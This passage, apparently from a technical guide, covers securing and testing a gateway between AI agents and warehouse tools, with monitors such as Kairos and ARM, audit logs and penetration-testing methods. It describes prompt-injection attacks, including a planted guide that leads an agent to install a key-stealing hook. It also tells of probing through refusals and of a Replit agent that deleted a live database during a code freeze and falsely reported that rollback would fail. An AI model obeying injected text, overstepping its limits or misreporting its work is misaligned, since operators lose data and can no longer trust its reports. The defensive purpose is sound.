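An operator who can't wait can use a command that abandons the undo, at the cost of the data's integrity.

CICS has stricter rules for its own log. If it detects that log data is missing, it lets running transactions finish where they can and shuts the region down. It can't determine what is missing, because a log with a gap may look consistent. Any transaction that needs the log to undo its changes stays suspended, and the region can't recover its unfinished work when it restarts.

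### A gateway that fails while agents are at work

A gateway needs the same kind of log. Before it sends a call that changes something, it should record the call, its identifier and the agent that made it. When the reply comes, it should record the result. If the gateway crashes while the returns agent is adding three of P-100, the log will be in one of three conditions after the restart.

| Log entry for the call | What happened | What the gateway should do |
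|---|---|---|
| None | The gateway never sent it | Treat a repeated call as new |
| Call recorded, no result | The database may or may not have added 3 | Ask the database whether it has processed that identifier, and refuse other changes to P-100 until it answers |
| Call and result recorded | The database answered | Return the recorded result if the agent repeats the call |

The middle row works only if the database stores the identifier in the same transaction as the new quantity. Otherwise, someone may have to count the items on the shelf.

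Once the restarted gateway has read its log, it should admit calls on records whose state is certain and immediately refuse calls on those in doubt, rather than leave agents waiting. If it has lost part of the log, it can't determine which records are in doubt, so it should refuse all changes to the stores it serves until someone has reconciled them. If it has also lost its table of grants, it should refuse reads too and make agents apply for new handles.

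Refusing everything could stop the warehouse for hours, so a manager may prefer to reopen the stock file and correct quantities later. That can be sensible for a stock count. The gateway should record who made the decision, and agents should be unable to make it.

Ordinary code in the gateway should handle recovery, not the agent. A CICS region restarts with its log and finishes its own work by fixed rules, whereas a restarted agent has at best a transcript of its conversation, and its model may misjudge what the agent had completed. The gateway should also check an agent's undo request as it would any other change, because a steered agent could claim that a genuine update had failed and ask the gateway to reverse it.

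IBM warns against long transactions that keep updating data without committing, because CICS then can't clear older entries from its log. An agent's task may run for hours, so the gateway should commit each return separately. A task that stops halfway then leaves some of its work in place, such as the 180 items the returns agent had posted when the manager withdrew its permission. The log would at least list those items.

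### Undo, compensate or hold back

To reverse the changes to those 180 items, the gateway should subtract what the agent added rather than restore the old quantities, because customers have ordered parts in the meantime. This is *compensation*, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Some actions can't be fully offset.

| Action | Before it is final | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
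| Add 3 to P-100 | Undo it and restore 40 | Subtract 3 |
| Refund a customer | Hold the payment | Charge the customer again, which may fail |
| Email the stock list | Hold the message | Send a correction, which does not retrieve the list |

Compensation can fail or have effects of its own. The customer may have closed the account, and even if the compensation succeeds, they will see two unexplained transactions. A developer also has to write the compensation separately for each tool. Agenra, for instance, checks calls before they run but does not roll back earlier ones if a later one fails.

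Email doesn't fit two-phase commit either, because an ordinary mail server can't guarantee that it will send a message and then hold it until the transaction commits or aborts. The gateway can use an outbox instead. It stores the message in the same database transaction as the stock update, and a separate program sends it after the commit. If the update fails, the database discards the message too. If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it may send the message again, which is usually tolerable for a confirmation but not for a payment.

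### Kairos: decide later

A monitor that can only allow or stop a call must decide as soon as the call arrives. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often too early, because an attack's first step can look exactly like legitimate work.

In their example, Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent finds a guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a *hook*, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so a monitor that refuses them all blocks ordinary work, but allowing this one leaves the attacker's script in place.

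Kairos lets the agent carry on without making the change real. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and all its file changes and network requests must pass through a monitor outside it. The monitor handles each one as follows:

1. **Apply the policy.** The monitor refuses anything that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the data may go to that destination. It defers everything else.
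2. **Hold what it defers.** A changed file goes into a staging area that only the agent can see. A request that changes something elsewhere waits at a proxy, and the agent receives a stand-in reply.
3. **Let the agent continue.** Later actions may depend on the held one, so the monitor holds them as a group.
4. **Decide before anything becomes final.** A language model without tools, or a person, reviews the user's task, the policy, the sources of the values and what the agent has done since. The monitor then commits the group or discards it.

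The agent installs the hook in the staging area. When the agent saves its work, the hook tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks that request, and the reviewer, who now has evidence of what the hook does, discards the hook.

The reviewer rules only on deferred actions and can't override a refusal. If the reviewing model fails or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos counts that as a refusal.

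Discarding the files leaves the agent's conversation unchanged, so it may still contain a stand-in reply reporting success. Kairos therefore sends the agent a notice listing the actions it withheld, tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task, and permits another attempt only if the task explicitly requires the action. A database can undo a program's changes without such a notice, but an agent that believed the false reply might tell a customer about a refund that never happened.

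### Results and overhead

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The undefended agent fell for more attacks in these tests than in *Trident*'s tests with the same model, so the two sets of results don't show whether Kairos or Trident is the better defense. Kairos did better than the undefended agent under attack partly because of the notices. An agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, and the notice gets it to resume that task.

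When the team switched off both holding and review, so that Kairos refused whatever it would have deferred, attack success barely changed. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks, half as many as before. The policy therefore provided nearly all the security in this test, and holding and review together made the system usable. The test didn't measure holding and review separately, so a monitor that consulted the reviewer immediately might have done nearly as well.

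The main argument for waiting is also untested. None of the benchmarks includes an attack made up of steps that each look legitimate, the case where later evidence should help most. The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so the team connected Kairos through an adapter instead of running the agents behind the real boundary. The adapter had the name and arguments of each tool call, but the real monitor observes only files and network requests.

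On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks failed when later steps needed the real result of a held action. Those that continued past one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, and those with two or more at 62%. When attacks adapted over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded against Kairos, slightly more than the 7.7% against Progent. These attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's.

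The overhead is small. When there was no attack, the policy decided 83% of actions without calling a model, and Kairos used 17.7% more tokens. Under attack, it used 33.6% more. The real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request.

Holding works better for the warehouse's email than for its stock counts. Nobody else needs the nightly report before the gateway releases it, but holding a change to P-100 throughout an agent's task could delay other agents, as a long lock does. For counts, it is better to check the update, commit it at once and subtract it later if it was wrong.

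### A deleted production database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, an online development service, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin, who described the episode in public posts as it unfolded, had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

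Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that such a deletion should never be possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

Undo worked, but the agent could reach the production database while doing development work, and the freeze was only an instruction to the model. Separate credentials for development work would have kept the command from reaching the live data. A gateway that held every deletion until Lemkin approved it would probably also have stopped the command, provided the agent had no other connection to the database.

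The agent's false report about the rollback could have done further damage if Lemkin had believed it and started rebuilding the data by hand. People should get the state of their backups from the layer rather than from the agent. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete those backups, or one bad command could remove both the data and its backups.

### What undo cannot recall

A rollback can restore deleted records, but if the agent had published Lemkin's records instead of deleting them, a rollback could not have taken back what others had already seen.

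Even a request that only fetches a web page can disclose data, because an agent can put a password in the address it requests. Kairos can't give the agent a stand-in for a page it needs to read, so it decides whether to allow these requests before sending them. It lets traffic to the company that runs the agent's model through without a decision, so that company may receive whatever the agent reads, even if Kairos later discards everything the agent did with it. An installation that can't accept this has to run the model itself or keep the records away from the agent.

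## Detect probing and test the layer

The layer can reveal information even when it refuses a request. Suppose the reporting agent asks for part P-900, which it may not read. If the layer answers "not permitted" for records that exist and "not found" for those that don't, the agent learns whether the warehouse stocks the part. *Probing* means making repeated requests whose outcomes reveal something about the data or the rules that protect it.

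An agent could find the largest increase the layer allows in about ten requests, even if it knew only that the limit was between 1 and 1,000, because each answer can halve the remaining range.

Probing is faster still when the system gives hints. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) describes a fault in TENEX, a 1970s operating system, that let a user work out how much of a guessed password was right. Finding a password of N characters from an alphabet of m then took at most N × m guesses instead of m^N. For eight letters, that is 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

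### Tracking what a refusal gives away

Suppose text planted by an attacker leads an agent to request a protected file. A monitor refuses the request, but the agent can now infer that the file exists, and it emails that fact to the attacker in its next call. The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that tracks only returned data does not flag it. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives this pattern its name and presents ARM, a monitor designed to detect it. An attacker can also combine many refusals to map what a system protects.

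ARM keeps a graph of the session, with a point for each call, including refused ones, and for each piece of returned data. It links each refused call to the agent's next call. Chinaei calls this link a *counterfactual edge*, because the next call might have been different without the refusal. ARM refuses any call reached by a path through such a link, and it makes this decision without a language model.

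Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks. One was the leak through a refusal. In another, text from an untrusted email passed through a formatting tool on its way out. The third used a contact record with a trusted name but an untrusted address. ARM blocked each one in under a millisecond. A simpler version, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none.

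Each attack was designed to test one feature that the simpler version lacked, so the result shows that the features work but not how often they would stop real attacks. Chinaei did not run a benchmark with live models or measure how many harmless calls ARM refuses.

That number could be high. If an agent mistypes a part number and is refused, the published procedure would also refuse its corrected call. ARM would record that second refusal and link it to the next call. The prototype may avoid this in a way the paper does not describe. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can block harmless calls and can miss a leak that comes several steps after the refusal.

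For the warehouse, a narrower rule would do less damage. After refusing a request for data the agent isn't allowed to read, the layer could hold the agent's outgoing email for review and let its other calls through.

### What to tell an agent that has been refused

Refusing a call without giving a reason is safest, but an honest agent needs the reason to correct its mistake. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals with and without reasons in LeanGuard, a system that checks tool calls against a formal policy. In one version, a refused agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the names of the rules it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 customer-service tasks with each version.

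| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later done properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The rise in completed tasks could be chance. The fall in blocked calls matters more here, because an honest agent that keeps repeating a refused call looks much like one that is probing. Explaining refusals reduces these repeats, which makes real probing easier to spot.

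Much of the conflict disappears if the layer treats rules and data differently. It can explain a rule freely, as long as the rule still works when callers know it. If the returns agent tries to add 390 units, the layer can reply that the limit is 10. Keeping the limit secret would add little protection, since a few requests would reveal it. Abbott and colleagues made a similar point in 1976, when they called secrecy a very poor method of protecting hidden entry points for system programmers.

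However, the layer should not reveal facts about data that the caller may not read. For P-900, it should give the reporting agent the same reply whether or not the record exists, and should take about the same time to send it. The reply can include a reference number so that the manager can look up the real reason in the log.

Some helpful replies disclose data by accident. Sankar and colleagues also built a search that looks for a permitted call close to a refused one. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. In one example, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the search changes a proposed payment of 70 to 40. That correction reveals that 40 units are left, so the layer should offer it only to callers who may see the balance. The agents in the tests never received these corrections, so the effect of the corrections on task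 completion is unknown.

The layer also cannot give an agent the full reason and rely on it to keep that reason private. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse the web with private information about their users. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in 784 of them it revealed the information through a later choice, such as opening the guide to the user's own subscription plan.

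### A log that callers cannot change

No single request reveals a probe, so the layer has to keep a record of them. IBM's mainframes had one in the System Management Facility (SMF), which could produce more than a hundred types of record about jobs, files and devices. Abbott and colleagues thought that it looked like a useful audit trail, but found three weaknesses in it:

1. Users could alter its files.
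2. A user who had broken into the operating system could stop SMF from recording what they did.
3. A system crash destroyed the most recent records.

Landwehr and colleagues describe another flaw in MVS, a later IBM system. A user without permission to open SMF's files could still reserve them for exclusive use, which shut out everyone else.

The log on the UNIVAC 1100, another common government system, had different gaps. It recorded that a job had reserved a file, but not whether the job had read or changed it. A program could also supply its own routine for handling errors, and the system ran that routine without logging the error first, so an attempt to reach protected memory could leave no trace. A layer for agents should log each refusal before it sends the reply.

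For the returns agent's attempt to set P-100 to 430, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and operation number | 14:03:22, no. 88317 |
| Agent | Returns agent |
| User | The clerk's user ID |
| Tool and arguments | `update_record`: part P-100, quantity 430, note "3 returned" |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Rule applied | Quantity may rise by at most 10 |
| Policy version | 12 |

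*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that records the result of every rule, not just the rule that decided the outcome. This helps when someone later asks whether a changed policy would have allowed the call. *Clawed and Dangerous* adds to the record the permission token that the agent used and the number of times its plan has changed since the user approved it.

Arguments are the log field designers are most likely to leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the minimum log fields in one specification, AIMS, include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. Such a log would show the theft of the stock list only as an email from the reporting agent, which sends one every night.

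Logged arguments can contain private data and malicious text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends redacting sensitive fields. The warehouse should be careful about asking an agent to investigate an incident, because the supplier's note could steer that agent when it reads the log.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log the agent's reasoning as well, including plans it rejected. This log can help explain a mistake, but the model writes the reasoning in it, so it should not replace the layer's own record of what happened.

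Agents, their users and the tool servers must not be able to change or delete log entries, reserve the log or switch it off. The gateway has to add entries but should not be able to change old ones. A common protection, which ARM uses, is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

A person who controlled the gateway could still rewrite an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore checks the chain against a checkpoint that another party holds. The gateway could, for example, send its latest hash to the company's auditors every hour, so they would notice if anyone changed an earlier entry.

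A chain of hashes also can't reveal actions that were never logged. To find them, the warehouse needs a second record that neither the agents nor the gateway writes, such as the mail server's own list of sent messages. If that list contains a message from an agent with no matching entry in the gateway's log, agents can send mail without going through the gateway.

SMF's third weakness is that it can lose records in a crash. The layer should avoid this as the gateway's recovery log does, by writing each entry before acting. If the layer can't save the entry, it should refuse the call.

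### Most refusals will be mistakes

Suppose the warehouse's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. A check catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest.

| | Calls | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 |

The check refuses about 109 calls a day, and fewer than 10 of those refusals are correct. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take more than three and a half hours a day, mostly to confirm that nothing was wrong. A harmful call would still get through about every two days.

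Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of refusals that are right. Even if the check caught all 10 harmful calls, only 9% of its refusals would be right. To make half of them right, the warehouse would have to cut wrong refusals from 1% to about 0.1%. Precise rules for a few fixed jobs can probably achieve that, but a model that judges whether a call looks suspicious may not.

A single refusal is weak evidence of an attack, but several in one task are much stronger evidence. Suppose a task takes 20 calls and each legitimate call has an independent 1% chance of refusal. The chance of three or more refusals in a legitimate task is about 0.1%. With 500 tasks a day, an alarm set at three refusals would give a false alarm about once every two days, which a manager could easily handle.

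Real refusals are not independent, because agents repeat themselves. When one of the Qwen models received no reasons, it made an average of 1.9 blocked calls for each action that LeanGuard refused. The alarm should therefore count exact repeats of a refused action as one. It should also add up refusals by user and by target, since a prober could spread its requests over several agents or days.

The layer has to count a failed attempt before it replies. Abbott and colleagues describe a login flaw in which the system failed to count a wrong password if the user pressed the interrupt key just after submitting it.

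When the alarm goes off, the layer can cancel the agent's handles and flag the log for a person to review. If the agent is honest, cancelling them interrupts only one task.

### Seven kinds of flaw to look for

A log helps catch someone probing for flaws, but it is better to find the flaws first. Abbott and colleagues sorted operating system security flaws into seven classes, which they expected to recur in different manufacturers' products. The classes also work as a checklist for testing a tool layer.

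| Class of flaw | Example from the 1976 study | Example in a tool layer |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete parameter validation | The system checks only the first command in a list | The layer checks only the first of several updates in one call |
| Inconsistent parameter validation | One routine accepts a name with a blank in it and the others reject it, so a user can grant access and be unable to revoke it | The tool that grants access accepts an agent name ending in a space, and the tool that revokes access does not |
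| Implicit sharing of confidential data | The system leaves other users' passwords in memory that a program can read | A database error message gives an agent part of a record it may not read |
| Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialisation | A program changes an address after the system has checked it | Two updates both pass the daily limit because the layer checks both before it counts either |
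| Inadequate identification, authorisation or authentication | Some access methods skip the permission check, and any user can call them | A new export tool reads the stock file without requiring a handle |
| Violable prohibition or limit | The manual gives a maximum table size that nothing enforces | The documentation limits notes to 200 characters, but the layer stores longer ones |
| Exploitable logic error | The system changes a file directory, then checks the user's authority to do so | The layer sends an email, then checks the address |

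A reviewer can write at least one test of each class for every tool, which makes at least 21 tests for the warehouse's three tools. Return codes deserve particular attention. Abbott and colleagues put them in the third class because an attacker can learn more from a message such as "password OK" than the designer realised.

All seven classes are faults in the layer itself. The layer worked as designed when the stock list was stolen, so the reviewer needs an eighth class for agents, which covers permitted calls prompted by untrusted text. To test for it, the reviewer plants a harmless instruction in a record and tracks what each agent does after reading it.

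### How penetration teams worked

VM/370 was IBM software that let several operating systems share a mainframe, each in its own *virtual machine*. *Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976), published in IBM's own journal, reported on a study of VM/370's integrity.

Penetration studies of the period followed the *flaw hypothesis method*, which System Development Corporation developed while testing its clients' computers. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, describe three stages:

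1. The team studies the system and lists suspected flaws, based on past weaknesses, unusual or forbidden commands, and its own experience.
2. It tests each suspicion by reasoning, then against the program listings, and if necessary on the machine.
3. It works out whether a confirmed flaw belongs to a wider family, and uses the family to suggest new suspicions.

Landwehr and colleagues summarise three of the VM/370 flaws, all involving input and output. The first arose from an oversight in checking status codes, together with the processor and the disk channels running at the same time.

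The second came from an exception that VM/370 made for ISAM, an older IBM access method for keyed records. ISAM used channel programs that changed themselves while running. To support this, VM/370 ran parts of those programs directly from the user's memory, where an attacker could alter them and so overwrite VM/370.

In the third, VM/370 checked each channel program in advance, assuming that every command had one fixed meaning. But the hardware could interpret the same words in two ways, so the program that ran was not always the one VM/370 had checked.

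The last two suggest where to look in a tool layer. A reviewer should list every exception the layer makes for an older tool or client, and find out who could imitate that tool or client. The reviewer should also check that the gateway and the tool server interpret each request the same way. For example, the layer should refuse a request that names one tool in its header and another in its body.

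The Michigan study shows how much outsiders can find when they have good information. Its twelve students had no formal experience of penetration techniques, and the system was so large that there was some doubt whether they could find flaws missed by people who worked on it regularly. But the computing centre gave them the source code, the internal documentation and lectures by its programmers, and within one semester they found several ways to take complete control of the system. A company that tests its agent layer should likewise give the testers its code and policies, because an attacker may eventually get hold of them.

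### What proofs, benchmarks and attackers can establish

A proof covers every case within its assumptions. Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal meaning of its policy for any history of calls, which rules out a kind of coding error that tests could miss. Like Agenra's proofs, this one can't show that the policy is missing a rule. It also assumes that LeanGuard receives correct facts about the outside world and that every important call goes through it.

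In the customer-service benchmark, which covers a fixed set of cases, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that LeanGuard's policy forbids. Guarded agents made none, as the proof already implied. The results from a separate language-model judge are more informative. The judge found breaches of the benchmark's written instructions in 9.7% of unguarded runs and in 6.5% of the guarded runs where agents received reasons. Some of those verdicts were wrong, but others concerned requirements that the formal policy had left out.

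Benchmarks are also the best way to find out how much protection interferes with ordinary tasks. On DTap, a set of attack tests, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the policy in that test let agents read but not write, so the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which seldom require any changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard does not check the agent's written replies, and attacks that did harm through them still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs.

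Even if none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The result gives no such bound for other kinds of attack.

In *adaptive red-teaming*, people or programs change their attacks in response to what the layer does. One successful attack proves that the layer has a hole, but if every attack fails, the team has shown only that it found none with the time and access it had. Hebbard and colleagues note that a penetration study cannot guarantee finding all the flaws, or even a given fraction of them. Still, several injection defences that did well on fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones, so testing a layer only on a benchmark is not a serious test. The testers should receive the same refusal messages as an agent, and their report should give the number of attempts and the time spent.

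### Acceptance criteria

The figures below are starting points for the warehouse, not established standards. A bank would want stricter ones.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Paths covered | From the agents' machine, with the agents' credentials, try every known route to the database and the mail server, including export commands and backup jobs | Only the route through the layer works, and the log contains every attempt made through it |
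| Harmful calls stopped | Run the flaw-class tests, at least 300 attacks that the developers have not seen, and a week of adaptive red-teaming | No email to an unlisted address and no change outside an agent's grant; at least 95% of other harmful calls stopped |
| Legitimate calls refused | Replay a month of ordinary calls on a copy of the stock file | At most 0.1%, or about 10 a day |
| Added delay | Time calls at the busiest hour, with and without the layer | At most 50 milliseconds for 99% of calls that need no human approval |
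| Recovery time | Stop the gateway halfway through an update, then restart it | Calls on unaffected records resume within five minutes, with no update lost or repeated and no gap in the log |

The reviewer should judge the second and third rows together, because a layer can pass one of them by refusing everything or the other by allowing everything. Agents' behavior varies between runs, so any test with a live model needs to be repeated several times.

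The warehouse should repeat the tests after every change to a model, a tool or a policy, including fixes. Landwehr and colleagues recount how testers of Multics, an operating system begun in the 1960s, wrote a program called the Subverter to check its hardware protection. The program found an instruction sequence that ran with the protection switched off. The manufacturer traced the flaw to an earlier repair for a different problem, and it had already installed that repair on every other machine of that type.
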